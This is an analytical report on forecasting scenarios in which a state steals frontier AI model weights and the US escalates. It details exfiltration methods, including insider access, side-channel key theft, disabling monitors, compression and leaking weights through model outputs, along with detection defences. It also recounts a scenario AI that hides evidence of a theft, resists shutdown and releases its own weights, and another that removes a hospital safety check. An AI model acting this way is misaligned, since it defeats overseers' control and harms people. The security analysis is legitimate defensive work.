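# Theft of frontier AI model weights as a trigger for US escalation in scenarios

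## What could be stolen, and what it means for a theft to trigger escalation

In several published forecasts of advanced AI, China steals a copy of the leading American AI model from the company that built it. The US government detects the theft and concludes that the Chinese state was responsible. It then tightens security at the company, ties it more closely to the military, retaliates against Chinese AI projects and speeds up American AI development.

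The best-known version is AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in which the theft happens in early 2027. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, had already included a scenario in which a nation-state steals a powerful model from an American developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that such a theft could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries.

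### Model weights

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and keep adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the text a little better each time. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who loads that file onto suitable chips has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook.

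Training a model's weights is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. A thief who copies the weights avoids having to assemble the chips, training data and know-how that a rival would need to reproduce the model honestly. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

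Running a model also costs far less than training it. RAND put the cost at the time at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The developer also can't see what a thief does with the model. Many of the limits on what a model will do are built into the weights, so someone who has the file can retrain the model to remove them.

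RAND lists two things the thief still needs to use the weights. One is chips to run the model on, and the other is the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, which a skilled team might work out from the structure of the file. A criminal who wants one working copy can meet these needs fairly easily. It is harder for a state that wants a large workforce of AI researchers, as China does in AI 2027, because the value of the theft then depends on having enough chips to run many copies at once. The file is also too large for the memory of a single AI chip, so the thief needs engineers who can spread the model over many chips and keep it running. The stolen file doesn't include the training data or the training code, and the victim goes on to build the next model.

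### Algorithmic secrets and distillation

Two other ways of losing an AI lead often get mixed up with the theft of weights.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished ideas and code about how to train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives a hypothetical example involving reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Its inventors published the technique. If a rival had stolen it beforehand, the rival would not have gained a working model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. For this reason, the study considers some secrets strategically more valuable than any single model. A thief would still need enough chips, data and talent to use the idea, so the shortage of chips that limits a thief of weights applies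 here too.

Secrets are also much easier to move than weights. Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the security supplement to AI 2027, compares one kilobyte of secrets a month with two terabytes of weights and puts the difference at a factor of about a million, although its own figures give two billion. It also suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights. Weights are easier to move than this comparison may suggest, because sending two terabytes over a month takes only about six megabits per second, roughly what a household uses to stream a film. The size of the file helps the defender only if somebody is monitoring or limiting what leaves the data centre.

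Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. It requires no access to the original model's weights, only the ability to ask it a great many questions, and it produces a model with different weights that reproduces some of the original's capability. Distillation is an ordinary engineering technique, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count distillation from reasoning models among the innovations that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with American models using far less computing power. American labs have complained about competitors who distill their models despite being forbidden to.

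The terminology is not settled. RAND's 2024 study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and lists distillation among the ways of attacking them. For judging the scenarios, it is better to separate distillation from theft of the weights file, because a distilled copy is usually weaker than the original and is made from answers the developer provides to customers with accounts. A government's mild response to distillation does not show how it would respond to theft of the weights file.

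### Who could take the file

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources and matches each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop it.

| Attack class | Security level that should stop it | Budget | Team and time | Typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | SL1 | up to $1,000 | one person, several days | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | SL2 | up to $10,000 | one person, several weeks | individual professional hackers |
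| OC3 | SL3 | up to $1 million | ten people, several months | criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but better access |
| OC4 | SL4 | up to $10 million | 100 people, one year | state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | SL5 | up to $1 billion | 1,000 people, several years | the most capable states, on their highest priorities |

The classes describe operations, and one state can mount operations of more than one class. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. A scenario's plot therefore depends partly on how badly China wants the model. A lab at SL4 should withstand most routine attempts by a Chinese intelligence agency but could still lose its weights to an all-out effort with a hundred times the budget. Even for SL5, the highest level,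 RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

Dean makes the scale stricter for AI 2027 by requiring a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt to take the weights in under two months. On that measure, he put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, and Google perhaps at level 3. These estimates are two years old and come from one forecaster, but they explain why the scenario treats a successful theft by a state as the default.

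A lab can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its algorithmic secrets only at level 2, because it thinks the weights are the likelier target. That would be reasonable for many companies, but a determined state could steal the less protected algorithmic secrets instead.

### Trigger, hardening, retaliation and escalation

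The scenarios tend to run several different responses together, and the word "escalation" then covers all of them. They need separating.

Hardening is defensive and consists of stricter security, vetting and monitoring at the labs. Retaliation is meant to penalize the thief and ranges from indictments and sanctions to sabotage or force. Escalation is a response that is more severe, or of a more dangerous kind, than the act that prompted it or the relations that preceded it.

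Hardening, retaliation and escalation overlap only in part. Moving a lab from SL3 to SL4 after a theft is only hardening, since it does no harm to China. Indicting the hackers is retaliation, but few people would call it more severe than the loss of a model that cost a fortune to train. A cyberattack that wrecks a Chinese data centre is both retaliation and escalation, because it destroys something, whereas the theft only copied something. But if the two countries had already been sabotaging each other's data centres for a year, another attack of the same size would not be escalation. Racing harder, the last item in the plot, is neither hardening nor retaliation. It may be the most consequential response, and a government could choose it without mentioning the theft.

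A trigger is an event without which a government would not have made a particular decision, or would have made it clearly later. A theft is not a trigger merely because it came before the decision or because officials mentioned it when they announced the decision.

Suppose a government has already decided to impose SL4 on its leading lab by December. In March it learns that a foreign state has stolen the weights, and it finishes imposing SL4 in November. It is hard to say whether the theft triggered the tightening.

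The theft probably doesn't count as a trigger here, because it sped up a decision the government had already made and would have acted on a month later. Large security programmes slip by more than a month for mundane reasons. Dean estimates that a top-priority effort to take a lab from level 3 to level 5 would take about twelve months, and nobody can forecast a project like that to within a few weeks.

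How long a delay counts as "clearly later" depends on the pace of events. In AI 2027, the American lead is only about six months before the theft, so a month is a sixth of it. Where progress is very fast and the original timetable was firm, a month could be enough. But anyone making that argument needs evidence of a firm timetable, which is scarce outside fiction.

The verdict would also change if the plan had no money or date behind it, because most such plans go nowhere until an event prompts the government to act. It would change too if the theft altered the content of the decision. If the government had intended to issue voluntary guidelines but instead put military counterintelligence officers inside the lab because of the theft, then the theft triggered that placement, even if some guidelines were coming anyway.

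AI 2027 is closer to the hard case than a quick reading suggests. Dean expects American labs to raise their security to level 3 in 2026, before any theft, simply because their models will have become more valuable. When the government steps in to help after the theft, he writes that the theft "partially" motivates it, along with the technology's growing attractions. Calling the theft a trigger in the strict sense would require knowing when Washington would have stepped in without it.

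### The record so far

Nobody has yet had to make this judgement about a real case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in January 2024. Neither involved a foreign state breaking into a lab.

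The finding still appears to hold in early December 2026, though a negative like this is hard to confirm. The nearest case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated criminal group carried out the breach that Fireworks discovered on 6 October. Later that month, intruders got into a cloud provider and used it to reach the company's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the earlier breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese site DoNews, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

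Intruders did get at model weights in 2026, but these were half-trained models belonging to customers of the hosting company Fireworks, not a finished model from a frontier lab. Fireworks linked the October 6 breach to criminals and has named no one for the later one. The criminals do not seem to have been after weights. Fireworks places the breaches in a wave of what Google's security researchers call "LLMjacking", in which hackers steal the credentials that give a business access to AI models and resell that access. Greig reports that the fraudulent charges in some incidents passed $100,000 in a single day. Stolen access suits a thief without chips better than stolen weights, because the model runs on someone else's hardware and the victim gets the bill. A state that wants to run a frontier model for years, unobserved, has much more reason to want the weights themselves.

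The lack of publicly known thefts is less reassuring than it looks. An anonymous poll at AI security workshops, which Dean cites, found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. A theft by a capable state might not appear in the public record. RAND notes that most intrusions by the more advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

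## The theft plot in published scenarios, step by step

There is no known case of a state stealing a frontier model, so forecasters have invented scenarios. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Romeo Dean, one of his four co-authors, also wrote the security supplement.

The authors built the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved, and on feedback from over 100 people. The theft takes place in February 2027, before the story splits into two endings, so it is part of both. That date is shortly after the authors think their forecast becomes much less well grounded. When they published, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can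 do most intellectual work), but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Beijing expects one chance

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain starts 2026 with about 3,000 employees and the security of an ordinary fast-growing tech company. Its model Agent-1 has made its research on algorithms 50% faster. AI 2027 estimates that if China stole the weights, Chinese research could speed up by nearly as much.

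By the middle of the year, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The head of the Chinese Communist Party orders the country's AI companies to pool their research, and construction begins on a huge data centre for DeepCent at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence agencies, which already obtain algorithmic secrets constantly, step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights.

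Stealing the weights is much harder. The file sits on a well-protected server, and OpenBrain has reached SL3, the security level that should stop criminal syndicates. China's hackers believe they can steal the file with help from spies inside the company, but perhaps only once, because they expect OpenBrain to notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security will be too good by then.

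So months before the theft, the thieves already assume it will be detected. A thief who expects to be noticed can put speed ahead of stealth, and has good reason to wait for a model worth losing the access for. By January 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has such a model, Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. Only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials are supposed to know what it can do. But the project also includes several Chinese spies, and Beijing has coerced many of them, for example through relatives in China.

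### What Washington does before the theft

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research in late 2026, well before the theft. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a flexible contract that avoids the usual procurement rules and carries a high-priority rating, though they are "not at all confident" about the form. In their original text, the contracting begins at this point, but on the current website the Pentagon is already "scaling up" its contracts, which places the start of the relationship earlier.

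In February 2027 OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI Safety Institute. The officials care most about its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

Someone at the meeting brings up nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. His advisers from the tech industry warn that a takeover would end the benefits OpenBrain produces. The President puts off any major step and adds security requirements to the Pentagon contract, but they come too late to stop the theft.

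Agent-2's abilities, not the theft, get the government's attention at this point. Officials are discussing nationalization before anyone in the story has discovered a serious theft. If the theft had failed, the Pentagon would still have had its contract and AI would still have been the second priority.

### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, once the Chinese leadership understands what Agent-2 is, it tells its spies and hackers to steal the weights. A text box describes how they might do it.

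The attackers start with an employee who has administrator access to the servers that run Agent-2. The employee may be willing, coerced or unaware of the plot. This access gives the attackers control of the servers, but the weights on them are encrypted. The attackers get the keys through a side channel, working them out from small traces in how the processor behaves. They then start a routine model update, or wait for one, because an update sends fresh copies of the weights to the servers.

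The thieves copy the file in pieces. About 25 servers each leak about 4% of the model, or roughly 100 gigabytes of a 3-terabyte file. Each server sends less than one gigabyte per second, and the data centre's outgoing connections can carry about a hundred times that. The thieves send the pieces to China by several routes and decrypt them there. The operation takes under two hours from the first break-in to the last piece.

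The numbers are roughly consistent. If the servers send their pieces one after another, the transfer takes about 42 minutes and never uses more than about 1% of the outgoing capacity. If they all send at once, it takes only a couple of minutes but uses up to a quarter of the capacity, which a defender could notice more easily. In the supplement, Dean assumes a larger file of 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 in April 2027. Sending 8 terabytes one piece at a time would take over two hours, so the thieves would have to run a few servers in parallel, which changes little about the plot.

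The main story covers the theft in a few sentences. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The signs of a nation-state operation are "unmistakable".

Those signs point to a state, but AI 2027 never explains how Washington works out which one. According to the text box, Russia tries to steal the same model at the same time and fails. The scenario then moves straight to the President retaliating against DeepCent. He doesn't publicly accuse China during the episode.

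### Three statements about detection

The story, the text box and the supplement describe the detection differently:

- In the story, a monitoring agent catches the transfer, and the White House apparently hears about it soon afterwards.
- In the text box, the attackers have either fooled the live monitoring or "outright disabled" it.
- In the supplement, Dean expects the US government to find out within a month.

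The blinded monitors and the detected theft can be reconciled. AI 2027 calls the operation a series of "smash and grab" thefts, meaning that they are fast but not covert. The thieves may need to blind the monitors only for the two hours that the copying takes. An agent checking the traffic records afterwards could then find the transfer, and the news could reach the White House well within a month. But AI 2027 doesn't spell this out, and someone who reads only the main story will think that OpenBrain's alarm simply worked.

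The month in the supplement comes from a small poll. At an online session in January 2025, ten participants considered what would happen if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027. They put the chance that the government would find out in under a month at 46.9%. Dean raised the figure slightly, reasoning that the government would pay closer attention to AI if it was advancing so fast. The supplement treats quick detection as the expected outcome, although the participants thought it slightly less likely than not, and in the story it happens almost at once. A scenario has to pick one outcome, so this is not a mistake, but it makes quick detection look more certain than the poll suggested.

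The poll on whether a theft would happen at all was larger and more lopsided. At a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state "will most likely steal" frontier weights from an American company before 2030, while 4 were neutral and 2 disagreed. People who attend AI security workshops are probably more worried about theft than other experts. The statement did not specify which state would do it or whether anyone would notice.

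### What Washington does after the theft

The White House puts OpenBrain "on a shorter leash" and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. Their first task is to prevent another theft. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it impractical to close every fast connection out of the data centres, though that would be the simplest way. OpenBrain shuts most external connections, but even right after the theft it keeps the ones between the data centres that are training the model, because cutting them would slow down the research. It protects these with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption.

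The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By now, 40% of China's AI computing power is at the Tianwan site, which China has cut off from outside networks. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Tensions rise, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

These attacks are retaliation, but in Dean's account both countries had already made minor attempts in 2026 to corrupt each other's training data. He estimates that American sabotage reduces the boost DeepCent's research gets from AI by 2% in December 2026, 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December. The theft makes both sides more aggressive, so the February attacks escalate an existing conflict, but the larger losses come only as the American hacking models improve.

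Dean also asked his ten participants to suppose the US government had discovered that China had stolen an AI able to solve every problem in Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. They saw only a 32.8% chance that the government would intervene urgently and raise security to SL5 within six months. Dean based his estimate of twelve months on that answer.

The table lists the American measures in order, with the reasons that the authors give for them.

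| Measure | When | Reason in the story |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contracts OpenBrain | late 2026, before the theft | cyber operations, data analysis and research |
| AI becomes the administration's second priority | February 2027, before the theft | Agent-2's hacking ability |
| The President adds security terms to the contract | February 2027, before the theft | a smaller step than nationalization |
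| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team | February 2027, after the theft | to prevent further thefts |
| The US launches cyberattacks on DeepCent | February 2027, after the theft | retaliation for the theft |
| Both countries move forces around Taiwan | February 2027, after the theft | to signal seriousness as tensions rise |
| Anyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance | May 2027 | algorithmic secrets are still leaking |
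| Washington tightens chip export rules and wiretaps OpenBrain staff | August 2027 | to win the race and protect algorithmic progress |
| The Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres | August 2027 | in case China threatens the American lead |

Only the new security staff and the cyberattacks follow directly from the theft. The military moves around Taiwan come after the theft, a failed round of sabotage and a general rise in tension, and the scenario doesn't separate these causes. The plan for strikes, the most alarming item, comes six months later, when AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research and the White House has realised what that means.

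China's DeepCent gets the stolen Agent-2 running, and after about a month it uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies do. By August, the theft has cut OpenBrain's lead from six months to two, although DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. (It is disputed whether China would then steal the next model too.) In September, OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve a new model, Agent-4, that seems to be working against the company. One of the main arguments against shelving it is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

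### A later scenario with two thefts

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the group's earlier scenario with two changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind it. Agent-4, which lets OpenBrain shut it down in one ending of the original, now resists.

China steals Agent-2 in early 2027 in this scenario too. DeepCent is over six months behind, and China has spies in each of the leading American companies. The scenario describes the operation only as successful and "not subtle". The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to all three companies' security teams and more security requirements to their contracts. The companies comply but keep racing, because each is afraid of losing to the other two.

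In this version, the theft leads only to hardening. No one sabotages DeepCent or moves forces around Taiwan. The author may have left out the retaliation to save space, since the scenario is only about 6,000 words long. He also assumes a US government that handles the rise of AI somewhat more competently. The same group has now told the story once with retaliation and once without, which suggests that they don't consider it essential to the plot.

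The US government reacts more strongly to a domestic accident than to this theft. In early summer 2027, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from the software that dispenses medication in a hospital network, and four patients die. The White House puts more federal overseers into the companies. Congress requires the companies to give their weights to the Department of Energy for testing and approves $1.5 billion for safety research.

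China steals Agent-4 in October. By then Chinese theft attempts are common, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work. It has developed its own goals and expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence. OpenBrain doesn't notice, and the Chinese hackers don't know that they had help.

In November, American intelligence discovers that DeepCent has a model vastly better than the one it had less than two months earlier, and nobody in Washington knows why. For the first time China is ahead, and AI becomes the government's top priority. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris. A committee of government employees and company leaders takes over the decisions that matter for national security.

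The theft of Agent-4 is a trigger in the strict sense, because without it DeepCent would not have jumped ahead and the President would probably not have forced the sale that month. The theft leads the US to race harder, but Washington never learns of it and so can't punish China for it.

Other events had also pushed the President to intervene. A leaked memo about Agent-4 had already caused a national outcry and driven Elaris and NeuroMorph to merge, and the President had ordered OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The jump in China's capability explains why he acted quickly, but the safety tests on the two companies' models better explain why the computing power went to Elaris rather than OpenBrain. In the original *AI 2027*, the White House also draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act if the American lead comes under threat. In both stories, the government turns to this law because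 it fears losing the lead, whether or not it knows of a theft.

Later in November, Agent-4 puts its own weights on the internet. The United States threatens to restrict trade with any country that runs the model and to expel that country's diplomats. It also offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections. No country in the scenario faces such heavy diplomatic penalties for stealing an American model.

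Kokotajlo comments at the end that so much geopolitical upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, feels a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because things like this happen quite often in the exercises his group runs.

### The discovery of Chinese infiltration

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the year before AI 2027 came out. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he describes the scenario that "most keeps me up at night". China steals the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models set off an explosion of progress. It then uses the model to automate its own research, which erases the American lead even if China had been far behind. The United States has to race through the most dangerous period with no time left to make its systems safe.

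He does not think every theft of weights would matter this much. In his view, stealing GPT-4 without knowing how it was made would not have helped China much, but stolen weights become decisive once the model can build its successor. The stolen model in AI 2027 is likewise valuable for the research it can do.

Aschenbrenner considers the leak of algorithmic secrets a more urgent problem than weight theft. He predicted in 2024 that American labs would leak the key ideas behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He argued that these secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and he thinks leaks are probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. If he is right, China could catch up without the weight theft on which the plot depends. AI 2027 also includes a steady leak of secrets, but it provokes a much weaker reaction than the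 theft of the weights.

*IV. The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, covers the American response. It predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. Most of the pressure comes from the technology itself, as AI systems start automating office jobs and there are frightening demonstrations, perhaps of an AI helping amateurs make bioweapons or hacking critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese infiltration of the labs will perhaps also "cause a big stir". The chapter later calls this discovery fairly likely to be "a major factor in the ultimate trigger", because everyone in Congress and national security will suddenly have a strong opinion.

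This scenario differs from the AI 2027 plot in a few ways. The alarm need not come from the theft of one file, because the discovery is that China has infiltrated the labs generally. Congress finds out, whereas in AI 2027 the company informs the White House. He describes a response centered on a national project with strict security, and doesn't dwell on punishing China.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the government would eventually impose strict security even without discovering infiltration, "if only on the cusp of superintelligence", when it finds the situation unbearable, so the discovery would affect the timing more than the outcome. He doesn't estimate how long Washington would otherwise have waited, but he expects it to be late. He gives the example of the atomic bomb. Officials set up a committee after Einstein's 1939 letter, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The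 White House in AI 2027 reacts much faster.

Situational Awareness imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous. They then receive intelligence reports, rather than an alarm from the lab, indicating that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The theft makes the delay much harder to justify, as DeepCent's two-month gap does in AI 2027.

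### Scenarios without a theft

Other scenarios reach a tight race without stolen weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures, neither of which involves weight theft. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese AI is spreading through the world's cheaper markets. The gap closes in this second future because Chinese companies smuggle chips, use data centres abroad, benefit from looser export rules and distill American models on a large scale.

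Anthropic's omission of weight theft is striking, since its own weights would be a prime target. The paper probably leaves theft out because Anthropic wants stricter export controls and action against distillation, and a story about stolen weights would have raised questions about the security of AI companies instead. The omission is not a prediction that no theft will happen. But if Anthropic is right about chips and distillation, the race could become just as close without a theft.

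The omission is understandable in exercises that are about something else. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President, and recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one version, "Two Moonshots", in which they have to deal with a Chinese crash programme and an American company's request for government support, and judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timeline and the company's request are true. Washington faces a similar problem in the multi-company scenario when DeepCent suddenly improves, since it has to act on China's capability without knowing where it came from.

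In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the AI race, players sometimes take military action. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that see themselves as falling behind do this to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers have become more worried about this over time. In AI 2027, by contrast, the leading country launches cyberattacks because its model weights were stolen. If the game is a good guide, a theft that brought China closer to the front could make Beijing less likely to use force.

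### The argument in five premises

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project disagree about a good deal, but the plot that readers tend to take from them comes down to five claims:

1. China succeeds in stealing the weights of the leading American model.
2. The United States finds out soon, within about a month at most.
3. Washington concludes that the Chinese state did it, with enough confidence to act.
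4. Washington answers forcefully. At a minimum this means imposing much stricter security on the labs, and in AI 2027 it also means sabotage.
5. The theft speeds up the race, because China now has a better model and the United States feels less able to slow down.

Retaliation against China requires the first three claims to be true and a President who then chooses to retaliate. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of being met given the ones before it, retaliation would follow in only about 41% of cases. The fifth claim requires less, because China can use a stolen model whether or not anyone in Washington knows about it. The theft of Agent-4 shows how the United States might then race harder without learning the reason. Doubts about detection and attribution therefore weaken the case that a theft leads to retaliation much more than the case that it speeds up the race.

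## Would the theft be noticed, and would the White House be told?

A theft can change what the US government does only if someone notices it and the news reaches people who can order a response. A lab can know for months before the government does, and an intelligence agency can know before the lab. The public may learn years later or never, but escalation doesn't depend on public knowledge. In AI 2027, the President retaliates without openly accusing China.

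The possible responses also depend on when the lab notices the theft. If it notices while the weights are being copied out, it can cut the connection. By the next morning it can't get the weights back, but the government still has time to tighten security at the labs and retaliate. After a year, the lab has probably replaced the model, and much of the reason for an urgent response has gone. AI 2027 and its security supplement put the discovery between almost immediately and a month after the theft.

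### Two minutes or two months

If the 25 or so servers in *AI 2027* all send their pieces at once, the 3-terabyte file is gone in about two minutes.

If the thief spread the same file over 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, it would need to move at only about 0.6 megabytes per second, some 43,000 times less. In the scenario, the data centre can send around 100 gigabytes per second, so the leak would use about six millionths of its capacity, too little to see on a graph of total traffic. A bigger file wouldn't help the defender much, since even the 10 terabytes that Dean expects by April 2027 could leave in two months at just under 2 megabytes per second.

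Moving the weights out slowly, though, means the thief has to stay inside the system longer, and each day brings another chance that an insider loses their nerve or an engineer finds something odd during routine maintenance. If that chance is 1% a day, the thief has only about a 55% chance of lasting 60 days unnoticed. Slowing down therefore helps if the traffic is the main thing likely to give the thief away, but otherwise it makes discovery more likely.

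A slow thief also risks ending up with an outdated model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 the month after Agent-2 is stolen, so a theft spread over two months would have delivered a model that OpenBrain had already surpassed. This supports the scenario's quick detection, because when AI is advancing that fast, a state has a strong reason to choose a quick theft even though it is more visible. If progress were slower, the thief could take more time, and quick detection would be less plausible.

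Limits on outgoing data affect how long the theft would take more than anything else does. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, the same size as the stolen file in AI 2027. The data centre in the scenario could send out nearly 3,000 times as much. If the operators capped outgoing data at what the users need, a thief who stayed within 1% of the traffic would take 100 days instead of minutes.

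AI 2027 is not quite consistent about how fast data can leave OpenBrain's data centres. Dean says the main challenge in reaching security level 3 for weights is restricting the fast connections out of the data centres, and he puts OpenBrain at that level by December 2026. Two months later in the story, the thieves find a data centre with 100 gigabytes per second of outgoing capacity. The company may need fast links between its sites for training, and a thief might gain access to those. But if OpenBrain had restricted its external connections as thoroughly as the supplement suggests, it is hard to see how the thieves could have copied out the whole file in under two hours.

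### A smaller file

Defenders who rely on the size of the file also have to account for compression. Brown and colleagues studied a case that is harder for the thief than the one in AI 2027. They assume that the thief has got into the servers and can read the weights, but can't walk out with a drive. The lab limits and inspects outgoing data, so the weights can leave only inside the model's answers to users.

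Their formula is simple:

days needed = (size of the model × compression) ÷ (data per user per day × accounts the thief controls × share of that data that can carry stolen material)

The calibration is for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief controls at most 200,000 accounts, at most a tenth of the data can carry stolen material, and compression shrinks the model 32-fold. Each day, the lab has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft. The results below use those maximum values.

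| What an average user receives each day | Days for the full model | Time for the compressed model | Chance of finishing unnoticed, full model | Chance of finishing unnoticed, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 6,000 | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| text and one image | 118 | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| text, image and half an hour of voice | 5.9 | 4.4 hours | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| all of these and half an hour of video | 0.16 | 7 minutes | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

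When the service sends out only text, compression turns a hopeless theft into one likely to succeed. Adding one image per user speeds up the theft even more than compression does. A lab could therefore slow a theft considerably by separating the servers that hold the weights from those that send images and video to users, with only a low-bandwidth connection between them, as Brown and colleagues also suggest.

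The last two columns depend heavily on the assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection. If that chance were 1%, the probability of finishing the compressed text-only theft unnoticed would fall from 83% to 15%. The authors acknowledge that the formula also leaves out the possibility that faster theft is easier to detect. The table therefore probably understates the chance of detecting the fastest thefts.

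The evidence for the compression is mixed. A thief can accept more damage to the model than a company serving customers, because the thief can repair some of it later with further training. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the 32-fold compression in the table, the score fell to 48.4. A model with 7 billion weights lost more than 9 points at only sevenfold compression, though it got much less retraining.

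The paper argues that larger models are easier to compress, partly because the weights of a 70-billion-weight model changed very little at 160-fold compression. But it did not test how well the compressed model answered questions, so the higher compression figures are an extrapolation for frontier models. Labs also often store each weight in one byte instead of two, which halves what the thief gains from compression. A state that steals a model to automate AI research might not want to give up several points of ability to save a few days.

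### Watching the answers

If the lab has blocked the faster ways to move the weights out, it can also check the answers its servers send out for hidden data. The model picks each word partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should produce almost exactly the same answer, so an answer that differs too much is suspicious.

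Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested this check on models of up to 30 billion weights. On one of them, it cut the information a thief could smuggle out to under 0.5% of what was possible without it. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

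However, if the thief could compress that model 16-fold, the 200 days would shrink to less than two weeks. A lab that relied on this check alone might therefore have much less than 200 days to respond.

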